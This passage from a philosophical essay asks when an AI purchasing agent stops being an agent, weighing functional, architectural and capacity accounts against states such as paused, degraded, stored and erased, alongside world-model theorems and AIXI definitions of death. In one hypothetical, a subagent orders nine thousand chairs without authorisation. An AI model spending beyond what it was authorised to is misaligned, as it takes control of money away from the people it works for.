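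Crediting the training process with a model's response is convincing when the system stores a separate answer to each situation its designers foresaw, because training had already prepared the response. It is less convincing when the situation is new. If the model works out that an unfamiliar penalty calls for orders of 200 boxes, it is using an ability it got from training to find an answer that training did not supply.

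The creation process matters more for the nightly script. While the agent was intact, it would have rewritten the script after reading about the penalty, so the agent and the script together passed the test. After the fault in DEGRADED, the script still runs the same code and places the same orders as it did the day before, but the system no longer contains anything that would correct it. On a functional account, the loss happened on the day of the fault, although someone who watched only the orders might date it to the first foolish purchase, months later.

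However, it would be odd to treat the creation process as the agent when asking whether something has stopped. If the training process were the agent, it would survive even in ERASED, where every copy of the model is deleted, because the firm's engineers could always train another. Kenton and colleagues want to detect goal-directed behaviour, so it makes sense for them to ask where it came from. But the operator wants to know what has happened to this system, so she should leave out any process that finished before she began looking.

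### Losing agency in one respect

Dung's account, which divides agency into several dimensions, allows a system to pass some tests and fail others. The first dimension, goal-directedness, is the tendency to seek out and maintain certain states in many different situations. Autonomy is the ability to function without intentional help, and a system has more of it if it relies on learning rather than on what its designers built in. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without an intermediary. Planning involves decisions that depend on one another over time. Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons, and Dung thinks a system has it if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons.

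People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate with their eyes but cannot otherwise move, score highly on every dimension except efficacy. The purchasing agent would be in a similar position if the operator revoked its credentials.

In DEGRADED, two parts of the system still work, with very different profiles. The table is based on the assumption that a person has to act on the model's answers.

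| Dimension | Model answering single requests | Nightly script |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Some: it picks the better quote | Minimal: it keeps stock above a set level |
| Autonomy | None: it waits for a request | Little: it runs on schedule but learns nothing |
| Efficacy | None | Some: it spends money |
| Planning | Lost | None |
| Intentionality | Uncertain | None |

Dung says one system has higher agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. By this rule, the model and the script cannot be ranked against each other, but the intact system has higher agency than either.

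Dung thinks the other dimensions of agency presuppose goal-directedness. A robot that moved entirely at random would need nobody's help to move, but would not be an agent. A system can therefore lose its efficacy or its ability to plan and still be an agent, but it stops being one when it no longer has any goals.

The script may well be goal-directed in Dennett's minimal sense. A higher degree of goal-directedness requires the system to represent both how valuable outcomes are and which actions lead to them. A system that acts from habit has only learned which actions tend to work. Psychologists can distinguish goal-directed action from habit in animals by devaluing an outcome. They train an animal to press a lever for food, make the food unappealing, and see whether the animal presses less before it gets any more of that food from the lever. The penalty on orders works in much the same way.

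Miehling and colleagues start from the definition in *Discovering Agents* and break it into three conditions. A system has "functional agency" if it can generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt to maintain or improve its performance when that relationship changes. Each condition comes in degrees. For example, a language model adapts through its context, a robotic gripper can also update its policy when part of it becomes less responsive, and a person can abandon a strategy altogether. A thermostat generates actions but doesn't meet the other two conditions.

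None of these conditions requires planning. The model in DEGRADED therefore keeps some functional agency if it still changes its answers when it learns that the consequences have changed, while the script has none.

The two accounts disagree more sharply about a fault that stops an agent from taking in anything new. Such an agent might plan well and buy sensibly for months using the prices it had before the fault. Dung could give it a lower score for autonomy and still call it an agent. Miehling and colleagues would have to say that it lost its functional agency on the day of the fault, even though every order since has been right. Their account gives the operator a better warning, because the orders will stay right only until prices change.

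### A broken agent or no agent

A can opener that doesn't open cans is still a can opener, and one might similarly call the system in DEGRADED a broken agent. Whether this is right depends partly on what gives a thing its function, which philosophers of biology have argued about for decades.

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) argues that a thing's function depends on its history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helps explain why there are hearts now. A diseased heart that can't pump has the same history, so pumping is still its function and the heart is defective. Millikan's theory also covers artefacts, which can get their functions from whatever produced them. *Functions From Regulation* (2004) gives the example of a stapler that won't staple, which is malfunctioning because somebody designed it to staple.

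Some writers group Millikan with Larry Wright, who held that an organ has a function if it is there because of what it does. Millikan rejects the comparison. She says Wright's "because" doesn't refer to what such organs did in the past, and she thinks only that history can explain why a defective organ still has a function.

Two facts about a trained model's history might give part of it the function of planning. Its developers intended it to plan, and training kept the changes to its weights that led to better results. Training in this way resembles selection within the lifetime of one organism. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* discusses Garson and Papineau's claim that this kind of selection can create new functions even when nothing is reproduced. If they are right, training itself could give part of the model the function of planning,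 and if they are wrong, the developers' intentions still could. Either way, the fault in DEGRADED doesn't remove the function.

Cummins (1975) takes the opposite view in *Functional Analysis*. He holds that a part has a function in a system if it can do something there that helps to explain what the whole system can do. For example, a worker's function on an assembly line is what they contribute to making the product. A heart that cannot pump therefore doesn't have the function of pumping. Cummins admits that people often identify a thing's function with what its designer intended. He sets these intentions aside, partly because the real and intended functions of some things, including complex computers, may differ.

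On Cummins's account, the planning part lost its function when the fault occurred, because it no longer helps explain anything the system can do. The script still has a function because it explains how the firm keeps paper in stock, but no part of the system has the function of checking whether the script's orders are sensible.

On Millikan's account, the planning part still has its function but is failing to perform it. Whether the whole system is still an agent is a further question, which depends on whether "agent" classifies things by what they are for, as "can opener" does, or by what they can do, as "swimmer" does. A broken can opener is still a can opener, so on the first reading the system in DEGRADED is a malfunctioning agent. On the second, it has stopped being an agent to the extent that it has lost the relevant abilities, just as someone who can no longer swim is not a defective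 swimmer but no longer a swimmer.

Millikan accepts that a thing can also work perfectly without the relevant history. If a cosmic accident produced an exact double of a person, the double's heart would have no function. Similarly, if a disk error produced a file identical to the firm's weights, no part of the new model would have the function of planning, even though the model could plan and buy chairs as well as the original. Millikan replies that nothing nearly this complex has ever come about by accident. That is a fair defence of history as a guide to function, but an accidental copy dealing with a supplier would still choose what to buy.

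Cummins's account has the opposite problem. If a part loses its function as soon as it can't perform it, it is hard to see how anything could malfunction. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* argues that this familiar objection is deeply flawed and that dysfunction has a role in explanations like Cummins's. It also suggests that this could help unify the two approaches.

The two accounts may be compatible. Millikan thinks that Cummins has explained what it is for something to function *as* a pump, which is different from having pumping as its purpose. In DEGRADED, the planning part still has planning as its purpose but no longer functions as a planner. Someone repairing the system needs to know the purpose. But the purpose was the same before and after the fault, so it can't be used to determine when the system stopped being an agent. That requires looking at what the system can do now.

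### Verdicts on the six states

The table gives the result of the penalty test, then what each of the two accounts of function implies. The third column assumes that the word "agent" works like "can opener".

| State | Would it adapt to the penalty? | If history fixes function | If present role fixes function |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAUSED | Only after someone resumes it | Agent | Agent, if an ability on hold counts |
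| IDLE | Yes, at the next task | Agent | Agent |
| DEGRADED | The model might, in single answers; the script would not | Malfunctioning agent | At most a weaker agent, without planning |
| PARTLY STOPPED | Yes, both subagents would | Agent with a part missing | Agent |
| STORED | Only after someone restores it | Agent out of use | No agent until someone restores it |
| ERASED | No | Not an agent | Not an agent |

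In PARTLY STOPPED, both subagents would change their orders if the operator could get the notice into their contexts. It is less clear whether they are one agent or two. The method in *Discovering Agents* groups decisions by the goals they serve, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it wrongly merges separate agents that share a goal. If the main process and both subagents were trying to keep the firm supplied, the method would treat them as a single agent, which now makes fewer decisions.

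We can apply Cummins's account without settling how many agents there are. When one kidney fails, the other can take over cleaning the blood. Similarly, a subagent that mainly collected quotes may now be the part that explains how the firm gets its chairs. To stop the buying, the operator has to find whichever part does it now, even if that part was originally there to do something else.

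## Architectural accounts: judging by which parts are present

On architectural accounts, a system stops being an agent when it loses a part or connection that agency requires. To judge whether the purchasing agent is still an agent, an engineer would therefore inspect its parts and how they are connected, rather than watch its orders or test how it reacts to a penalty.

In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong compares someone who judges by behaviour to a field biologist watching an unfamiliar species, and someone who judges by architecture to a physiologist. The physiologist studies how systems that are clearly agents work inside, then uses the findings to decide the doubtful cases. Wong thinks we need both approaches, partly because we would surely stop calling something an agent if we looked inside and found nothing that could support agency. Suppose the firm discovered that every order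 its agent had placed came from a list somebody typed up a year earlier, which had matched the firm's needs by luck. The orders would be just as good, but few people would still credit them to an agent.

How the parts are connected also matters. If the stock reports go to a folder that the model never opens, the system has a source of information and a model that could use it, but it buys without using that information.

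### Three lists of requirements

Belief-desire-intention models, which have a long history in AI research, require three kinds of internal state. A belief is information about how things are, a desire is a preference for some state of affairs, and an intention is a commitment to a course of action. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) traces these models to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that intentions differ from desires because they limit what an agent considers later. Once the purchasing agent has settled on a supplier for the new desks, it can arrange the delivery without comparing all the suppliers again.

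Chai and Railton list seven capacities of agents. An agent can represent its surroundings, its own state and the actions open to it. It has goals, and it uses them and its representations to work out how valuable each action would be. It selects and starts actions, plans sequences of them, and learns when results differ from what it expected. The seventh capacity, autonomy, is the ability to do all this more or less without outside control. Each capacity comes in degrees, and a system can have very little of some of them. A sponge larva has only a precursor to a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor itself. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it has some claim to being an agent.

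Ferreira sets a minimum of five elements:

- standing intent, meaning goals that the system stays committed to;
- perception of its situation;
- appraisal of what matters at the moment;
- selection of behaviour within limits;
- feedback that leads it to revise what it does.

Each element may be present only in part, but a system that entirely lacks any one of them is not an agent, however capable it is otherwise. Ferreira argues for these five elements but reports no experiments.

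The intact purchasing agent plausibly meets this minimum. Its instructions commit it to keeping the firm supplied, it reads stock levels and quotes, and it stays within a budget. It treats a shortage of printer paper as more urgent than a delayed bookcase, and it drops suppliers who deliver late.

Ferreira also uses the phrase "agency loss", but to mean an agent's departure from what someone authorised it to do. A subagent that orders nine thousand chairs without authorisation shows agency loss in this sense, though it may be as much of an agent as before.

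### Taking away one part at a time

Suppose an engineer starts from the intact agent each time and removes planning, memory, perception or action.

Without planning, the agent can compare two quotes but cannot work out a series of purchases. On a belief-desire-intention model, it can no longer form complex intentions. A plan already in its notes, such as furnishing the new office by March, may still guide its choices until the plan is complete or out of date. Chai and Railton would give the agent a lower profile, a little closer to the larva's, but still call it an agent. Ferreira treats planning as part of the intelligence that uses the five elements, not as one of them, so an agent that cannot plan still meets the minimum if it changes what it does in response to results.

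The effect of removing memory depends on which memory the engineer removes. Deleting the notes file leaves the context and whatever the model learned in training, so the agent loses its beliefs about particular suppliers but can form new ones during a task. If the engineer also clears the context before every call, no belief or intention lasts from one call to the next, which leaves little for a belief-desire-intention model to describe. Chai and Railton reserve episodic memory, the memory of particular events, for more sophisticated agents, but any agent that learns from results has to retain some information from them. Ferreira leaves memory out of the five elements of agency, holding that it supports agency without constituting it. But deleting all memory would still remove two of the five, because a standing intention has to be stored somewhere and feedback can't revise anything that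 doesn't carry over.

The engineer removes perception by cutting off the stock levels, the quotes and the suppliers' emails. The agent keeps its beliefs, desires and intentions, and goes on buying while its beliefs grow less accurate. The loss also affects other capacities on Chai and Railton's list, because some of them depend on each other. Expectation combines representation with goals, and learning compares expectations with what happened, which an agent that cannot observe anything cannot do. The system is no longer an agent by Ferreira's minimum, even if next week's orders are sensible. However, the cut would have to be complete. Ferreira counts information about the system's own condition as perception, so error messages from a failing tool might keep this element partly present.

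The engineer removes action by disconnecting the tools. The agent keeps its beliefs, desires and intentions but cannot carry out what it intends. Chai and Railton do not list the power to affect the world as a capacity, but their capacity for decision-making includes starting an action, and the only thing this agent can still start is its own text. Ferreira counts waiting, asking and deliberately doing nothing as behaviour, so an agent that can no longer buy anything may still be choosing what to do.

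| Part removed | Beliefs, desires and intentions | Seven capacities | Five elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Agent while its old plans last, then doubtful | Agent with a lower profile | Agent, if it still revises what it does |
| Memory | Agent if it keeps its context, hardly one otherwise | Agent with a lower profile | Agent if its goals and some feedback survive |
| Perception | Agent with outdated beliefs | Agent with a much lower profile | Not an agent |
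| Action | Agent | Agent with a lower profile | Agent |

The operator should not use this table to decide what to disconnect. Taking the tools away from the system, the script and the subagents stops the spending, but what remains still counts as an agent on all three lists. Taking away perception ends the system's agency by Ferreira's standard, but the system might then order the same chairs every day because it can't detect that they have arrived.

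### When a part is hard to remove

An observer can't always tell whether a part is gone. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes how engineers got language models to plan by prompting them to split a task into steps, and how developers now often train this habit into the models. If an engineer deletes a planning prompt from the purchasing agent's harness, the model may still write a plan. The subagents call the same model, so they may be able to plan too.

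Memory can be just as hard to remove. Most of what the notes file contained may also be in the firm's order history, old emails or the subagents' contexts, and an agent with access to these could rebuild its notes in an afternoon. The engineer has removed the file, but whether she has removed the agent's memory depends on whether "memory" means the record itself or the ability to recover what was in it.

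Some abilities have no separate part behind them. Many writers hold that an agent needs a world model, roughly whatever lets it predict what will happen. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that people define the term loosely, and that a single model can both predict events and choose actions. An engineer could not remove the world model from such a system and leave the rest. Even finding where a model holds some information may not help. Arghal and colleagues altered one layer of the activations that encoded a model's map, and the model's moves did not change.

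Ferreira deals with this by counting an element as present if something in the system plays that element's role in organising behaviour. If a subagent takes over the planning, for example, the system can still plan. This seems right, but it brings the account close to a functional one, since we find out what role a part plays by changing something and seeing what happens. The main remaining difference is that Ferreira decides in advance which roles something in the system has to fill.

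### A theorem about world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of finding the part by proving that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, whatever its architecture or training. A world model here is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another.

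The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent can observe everything and can get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions available and does not choose at random. Each goal is either a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as getting a quote, then approval, then delivery, or a choice between such sequences. The number $n$ is the depth of the goal. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, so $\delta=0$ describes a perfect agent.

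Under these assumptions, anyone who can see what the agent would do for each goal can work out every transition probability $P$ to within a certain error. If $\hat P$ is the estimate, then

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method is to offer the agent choices between incompatible goals. Suppose that a supplier delivers on time with probability 0.8. With its first action, the agent commits to one of two goals, either that at most $k$ of its next 20 orders arrive on time or that more than $k$ do. An agent that always picks the likelier goal will choose "more than $k$" when $k$ is 15 or lower and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 16 or higher. Dividing the switching point, 16, by the 20 orders gives the probability of 0.8. A longer run of orders gives a finer estimate, which is why the error shrinks as the depth grows. For this supplier and a perfect agent, the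 formula limits the error to 0.57 at depth 2, 0.2 at depth 9 and 0.1 at depth 33.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The method may therefore work in cases the proof does not cover, though the environment was tiny. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot observe everything and to agents that choose partly at random, although the world model recovered from a randomising agent is less accurate. Both extensions make the theorem more applicable to the purchasing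 agent, which cannot see into its suppliers' warehouses and whose language model probably chooses words with some randomness.

The theorem also applies to damaged systems. Suppose that after a fault, the agent chooses as though the supplier delivered on time only half the time. The recovered probability is then 0.5, an error of 0.3. The formula allows an error that large only if $(n-1)(1-\delta)$ is at most about 3.6. At depth 33, the agent's chance of success on at least one goal is therefore no more than 11% of the best possible. At depth 5, the corresponding limit is 89%. A fault that rules out dependable success in long tasks may therefore hardly show in short ones.

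The inference does not work in reverse because, as Richens and colleagues note, an agent can have learned a good world model and still fail by planning badly. In DEGRADED, the weights and notes may still contain everything the system knew about suppliers. Richens and colleagues also stress that although the agent's choices encode the model, this does not show that the agent uses it to plan or for anything else. Damage to a component labelled "world model" need not matter if the agent's choices do not depend on it.

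The theorem supports the claim that nothing can be good at a wide range of long tasks without knowing a great deal about how its world works, but it doesn't make a world model necessary for agency. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal at goals it must achieve with its very next action without having learned anything about the probabilities. A system that only answers single requests may be in that position. Even a capable agent can be ignorant of rare events, so the purchasing agent might never have learned how often suppliers go bankrupt. Someone who thinks agency requires competence at a wide range of long tasks can take a world model as a proven requirement, but the sponge larva suggests that this standard is too demanding.

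### The view that there was never an agent

Some philosophers would object that the purchasing agent had no agency to lose. They take an enactive approach, which explains agency by how living things maintain themselves in their surroundings. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde published the definition of an agent that Abel and colleagues later used as a starting point. Under this definition, a system must have a boundary, which they call individuality, be the source of its own activity, and regulate its dealings with the world by norms of its own. Wong explains that these norms come from what the system needs to survive. A bacterium that swims towards food has a goal in this sense, because it will die if it doesn't eat.

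Barandiaran and Almendros apply these conditions to language models such as ChatGPT. A model fails the individuality condition because its own activity did not produce it and does not directly affect it. Once training is over, answering a question leaves no trace in the model. It fails the norms condition because it does not generate its own goals. It partly fails the condition of being the source of its activity because it responds when someone prompts it. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", but they also criticise people who dismiss language models as mere statistics and so overlook how much the models can do.

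If they are also right about the purchasing agent, it never had any agency, so the fault in DEGRADED destroyed only some useful abilities, and deleting every copy in ERASED ended a machine but not an agent.

One possible reply comes from Wong's general objection that architectural accounts favour the kinds of system they started from. Anyone who rules out other architectures needs to explain why those could not support agency. But defenders of the enactive view can answer that if nothing is at stake for a system, its goals seem to belong to somebody else.

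A better reply is that the purchasing agent is more than a language model. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to regain the agency he lost. The purchasing agent has notes too. What it buys on Monday changes what it reads on Tuesday, so its activity does affect it, provided that we count the notes as well as the weights as part of it. It also wrote the script that now starts buying every night without a prompt. There is therefore a stronger case for it than for a chatbot on two of the three conditions. Barandiaran and Almendros know about such additions and still write of "so-called" agents, and the condition on norms supports their caution, because the firm set the goals of keeping stock up and costs down, and the system loses nothing if the paper runs out.

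The reply only partly succeeds, so it may be simplest to grant that the system lacks agency in the enactive sense. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that language models can comfortably count as agents on views that define the mind by how it processes information. Whether or not we call the system an agent, it could plan, respond to news and correct its own script when intact and cannot now that it is degraded, and the operator needs to know when it lost these abilities. The enactive verdict matters more to someone worried about harming the system, because a thing with nothing at stake is hard to harm unless its interests have some other basis.

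### Verdicts on the six states

On the enactive view, none of the six states contains an agent. The verdicts below come from the three lists.

| State | Parts and connections | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| PAUSED | All in place, none working | Agent, if the parts need not be running |
| IDLE | All in place and ready | Agent |
| DEGRADED | Planning gone, and nothing corrects the script | Weaker agent on the seven capacities, probably none on the five elements |
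| PARTLY STOPPED | Main process gone, but each subagent has a model, context and tools | Two agents, or one without a centre |
| STORED | Parts kept as files, with no working connections | No agent until someone restores it |
| ERASED | None | Not an agent |

IDLE is an easy case even on the strictest list, because Ferreira allows that an agent may act only when someone tells it to.

How to judge PARTLY STOPPED depends on whether an agent needs a centre. Wong describes the philosopher Tyler Burge's view that an action comes from capacities that coordinate the whole organism, and not purely from one of its subsystems. On this view, if the main process did the coordinating, the subagents' orders are no longer actions of the original system, though each subagent may be an agent in its own right. Someone who accepts distributed architectures could say instead that the original agent still exists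 but has lost its largest part. Both sides would agree on which parts are present, so listing the parts cannot settle the question.

In DEGRADED, the system falls below Ferreira's minimum because its parts no longer work together. The loss of planning would not be enough by itself. The model can judge a quote but learns nothing from the nightly orders, and the script places orders without weighing what matters or revising anything. Ferreira calls a system that falls below the minimum but still holds someone's authorisation a "delegated system" rather than a delegated agent. The firm authorised this system to spend its money, and that authorisation did not lapse when the system stopped being an agent.

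## Whether a paused system is still an agent

The verdicts on PAUSED have all been conditional. The system is an agent if someone may resume it, if an ability on hold still counts, or if its parts need not be running. To reach a verdict without these conditions, we need to know what must persist through a pause for the agent to persist.

Agency may be an activity, like dancing, and stop when the activity stops. It may instead be a capacity, like being able to dance, and survive any pause that leaves the system intact. A third possibility is that agency ends only when there is no way back. The system in PAUSED is still an agent on both the capacity view and the no-return view, but the two views differ on a broken system that someone could repair. The system in DEGRADED can no longer plan, so on the capacity view it has lost at least part of its agency. On the no-return view, its agency has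 not ended if an engineer could repair the fault.

The activity view has trouble with ordinary working agents, because they work in bursts. While the harness waits four seconds for a supplier's website to load, nothing in the system is choosing anything. If agency stops when the activity does, the purchasing agent loses it and regains it hundreds of times in a morning. A defender can reply that activities have gaps, since a novelist is still writing her novel while she eats lunch. By that reasoning, though, the paused system is still ordering office chairs, because it is halfway through the order and will finish once someone resumes it. The activity view gives a different answer from the capacity view only if its defenders can say how long a gap may last.

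Under Chai and Railton's usage, PAUSED contains an agent but no agency, which avoids the problem. This usage is sensible, but it leaves open what "capable" means for a system that can do nothing until somebody intervenes.

### Sleep, anaesthesia and suspended life

People pause too. A sleeping bookkeeper makes no decisions about the accounts, but a loud noise would wake her, and nobody thinks she has stopped being an agent. Under general anaesthesia, she would not wake to a noise or respond to a prompt, but most of us would still call her an agent because she will act again, without any repair, when the drug wears off. The activity view gets both cases wrong, and so does a capacity view that requires her to be able to act now.

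Neither case is very close to PAUSED. The bookkeeper's body keeps working all night, clearing the drug from her blood and waking her without outside help, whereas nothing runs in the paused system until someone resumes it.

A better comparison is cryptobiosis, a state in which an organism's metabolism stops and can restart. A tardigrade, a tiny animal with eight legs, can dry out completely and return to normal when it gets wet. According to Nautilus' *The Animals That Exist Between Life and Death*, some species of rotifer, another microscopic animal, can revive after up to nine years in a dried state. It is hard to prove that metabolism has stopped and not just slowed down. One method is to feed an organism radioactively labelled glucose and look for carbon dioxide. This can detect metabolism at 0.01% of the normal level, and finds none in dried-out nematode worms.

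In *What it is to die*, the philosopher Gilmore takes these results as good but not conclusive evidence of a complete halt, and uses them to pose a paradox. A dried-out tardigrade is not alive, because it is not moving, growing or metabolising. It is not dead either, because it is undamaged and will be walking about again in a few months. These two claims can't both be true if, as it is tempting to think, everything is either alive or dead.

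Philosophers disagree about whether cryptobiotic organisms, such as dried-out tardigrades, are alive. Wilson counts them as dead and Steven Luper counts them as alive, while Fred Feldman, Gilmore and several others say they are neither. Gilmore points out that toasters are neither alive nor dead, so we already had a reason to reject the claim that everything is one or the other. In his view, to be alive is to be undergoing certain vital processes, and to die is to stop being capable of them. A dried-out tardigrade has stopped undergoing these processes but is still capable of them.

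So dying cannot simply be ceasing to live. Kind (2008) reports that Feldman made the same objection to what he called the standard analysis of death. Suppose that a tardigrade dries out, revives in the rain, and is later crushed by a rock. If dying were ceasing to live, it would have died twice. Cells that divide are another problem for the analysis, since they seem to stop living without dying. Gilmore, in *When do things die?*, finds none of the revisions he considers completely satisfactory.

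Gilmore argues by analogy that life requires activity. He holds that being alive is the same as living, and that living is like digesting or breathing, which an organism does only while the process is going on. He admits that this argument is far from conclusive. For agents, the same kind of reasoning suggests that activity is not required, since we still call a sleeping bookkeeper a bookkeeper.

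Luper defends the capacity view of life in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002). He calls an organism "viable" if it has the capacity for vital activities and "vital" if it is using that capacity, so a frozen embryo is viable but not vital. He prefers to call the embryo alive, since we use "dead" for things that have lost the capacity, but he accepts that someone could reserve "alive" for organisms that are both viable and vital. The disagreement is then mostly about which of the two words "alive" should match. The operator can make the same distinction for PAUSED by reporting that the system is able to act but isn't acting.

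Luper also distinguishes reviving something from restoring its life. People can revive something only if it still has the capacity to live, as when they thaw a frozen embryo. Restoring life means giving back that capacity after it has been lost. Luper imagines a machine that chops him into cells or atoms, stores them, and later puts them back exactly as they were. Even if he existed again afterwards, he would not have been alive while his parts were in storage.

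Resuming PAUSED is clearly a revival. It is less clear whether restarting STORED is one, because the system is now a set of files with no working connections between them. But the files keep every detail of how the parts fit together, and loading them is routine. A suspended process is also only data in a computer's memory, so PAUSED and STORED may differ only in how many steps it takes to restart them.

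### A capacity that cannot show itself

A wine glass packed in foam will not break if someone drops the box. It is still fragile, because the foam protects the glass without changing it. Philosophers say the foam masks the glass's disposition to break. We can test for a mask by removing the obstacle without changing the object, then seeing whether the disposition shows.

Suspension masks the purchasing agent's abilities in this way. If paper runs low during the pause, the agent doesn't order more, but once the operator lifts the suspension, it orders paper without needing repair or new training. Revoking its credentials masks only its ability to buy. In IDLE, the agent is unobstructed and just has no occasion to act, like a glass standing on a shelf. In DEGRADED, the ability is missing rather than masked, so someone has to put it back.

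It isn't always clear what counts as an obstacle. Suppose the fault in DEGRADED is one wrong setting in the harness, which cuts off every answer after a single sentence, leaving no room for a plan. We could describe the setting as an obstacle, so that the system could plan all along, or as part of the system, so that the system was broken and correcting the setting is a repair. Both descriptions fit. The more of the system someone has to change before the ability returns, the stronger the case that the ability was gone.

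Gilmore considers three definitions of being capable and rejects them all. On the first, an organism is capable of vital processes if current technology could restart them. He imagines falling into an icy lake in 2020, when doctors could revive him with technology developed after 1970. His great-grandfather fell into the same lake in 1920 and was in exactly the same physical condition. On this definition, Gilmore has the capacity and his great-grandfather lacked it. Gilmore rejects the definition because he thinks a capacity of this kind has to depend on what is inside the organism.

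Another definition counts an organism as capable if nothing in the past or present of the whole world rules out a restart, but this has the odd result that an organism can die before anything has happened to it. Gilmore imagines a cryptobiotic organism on a ledge below a cliff, where a chance event dislodges a house-sized block of granite high above it. From that moment the organism will never revive, so by this definition it has died, although the block has not reached it yet. The paused purchasing agent would be in the same position if a deletion job that nobody could stop were scheduled for midnight. At eleven o'clock every part of the agent would still be intact, even though it would never run again.

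The remaining definition depends only on the organism's internal condition and the laws of physics. Gilmore imagines a frozen bacterium whose chromosome breaks into pieces. It seems to be dead, because it would rot if it thawed. But no law of physics prevents some extremely advanced technology from putting every molecule back, so on this definition the bacterium never lost the capacity to live.

That is a serious problem for the no-return view. If "no way back" means that a return is physically impossible, even ERASED has a way back, because no law of physics prevents someone from writing the same numbers to a disk again. The view needs a narrower definition of "way back".

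Gilmore offers no definition of his own, but he compares a cryptobiotic organism to a computer that is switched off but in perfect working order, and a dead organism to a computer that is broken and won't turn on. By that standard, PAUSED has kept its capacity and DEGRADED has lost some of it, even if it is easy to repair.

### Death in a model of an ideal agent

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death mathematically using AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but the model is simple enough to allow a precise definition of an agent's end.

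The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward. The agent is a policy that takes the history $h$ of earlier actions and percepts and gives the next action. The environment $\nu$ assigns a probability to each percept that might come next. Normally these probabilities would add up to 1, but here they can add up to less. The shortfall is the measure loss:

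$$L_\nu(h\,a_t)=1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h\,a_t).$$

Suppose that after the purchasing agent places an order, the goods arrive on time with probability 0.7, they arrive late with probability 0.2, and the supplier refuses to ship them with probability 0.05. If no other percept is possible, these probabilities sum to 0.95, so the loss is 0.05. Martin and colleagues interpret this loss as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no further percept. The policy can choose an action only after a history that ends in a percept, so an agent that receives no further percept takes no further action.

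They also consider defining death as a state that the agent cannot leave. In a death state, the agent receives the same percept in every cycle, whatever it does. The purchasing agent would be in one if every command it issued returned the same error message forever. A system can therefore be dead by this definition while still issuing commands.

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent which maximises reward will behave the same way under both definitions, provided that the reward in the death state is zero. They take any environment $\mu$ in which percepts may fail to arrive, and construct an environment $\mu'$ in which they always arrive. Ordinary percepts keep the same probabilities, and the missing probability goes to a special death percept, which has a reward of 0 and repeats for ever. Every policy $\pi$ then has the same value in both environments:

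$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h)=V^{\pi}_{\mu'}(h).$$

The value of a policy is the sum of its future rewards, each weighted by its probability and discounted by how far ahead it is. Histories without the death percept contribute the same amount in both environments. Histories with it add terms in $\mu'$, but each has a reward of 0.

Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, but it can when death has zero reward. An agent that expects a reward of 0.6 in every cycle won't take an action that leads to certain death, because death is worth 0. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, carrying on is worth $-0.4$ per cycle. Death is still worth 0, because a dead agent receives no percept and so has no reward to subtract from. The agent therefore chooses death.

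The theorem is about the agent's choices, but an operator would not treat the two kinds of death as equivalent. A system stuck in a death state still uses electricity, and if it sends the same failed command every second, the operator might well want to know why.

Martin and colleagues do not discuss pauses, but their definitions determine how the model handles one. The index $t$ counts cycles, not seconds. Suppose the purchasing agent asks for a quote in cycle 40, the operator suspends the agent over the weekend, and it receives the quote on Monday. The history contains the request, then the quote, then the action in cycle 41, just as it would if the quote had come back within a second. No percept is missing, so the agent did not die. The same is true of a ten-year pause. Later rewards are not discounted more because of the wait, since the discount depends on the number of cycles, though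 the quote itself may be worse. The agent could infer the pause if the quote had a date on it, but the model itself does not represent finite pauses.

Under the no-percept definition, a pause that never ends is a death, because the percept for cycle 40 never arrives. Suppose two firms suspend identical systems on the same evening. One resumes its system in March and the other never does. Only the second system died that evening, although nobody could have found any difference between them at the time. Gilmore would presumably object, as he did to the block of granite, that this makes a death depend on events outside the thing that dies.

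*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) points out that AIXI interacts with its environment from the outside, like a person playing a video game, and that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. Although an AIXI agent can die, the model therefore can't represent DEGRADED, in which a fault changes how the system chooses.

### Missing probability as ignorance

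*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, December 2025) questions whether the measure loss has much to do with death. AIXI forms its expectations by averaging the predictions of a huge number of programs. Some of these programs eventually stop producing predictions, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. When one stops, the probabilities add up to less than 1, even if the agent is about to receive a percept as usual. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to interpret the shortfall as total ignorance about what comes next, and they know of no strong argument that it tends to match the chance of death. In the delivery example, the missing 0.05 could then belong to any of the three outcomes, so the probability of delivery on time would be between 0.7 and 0.75.

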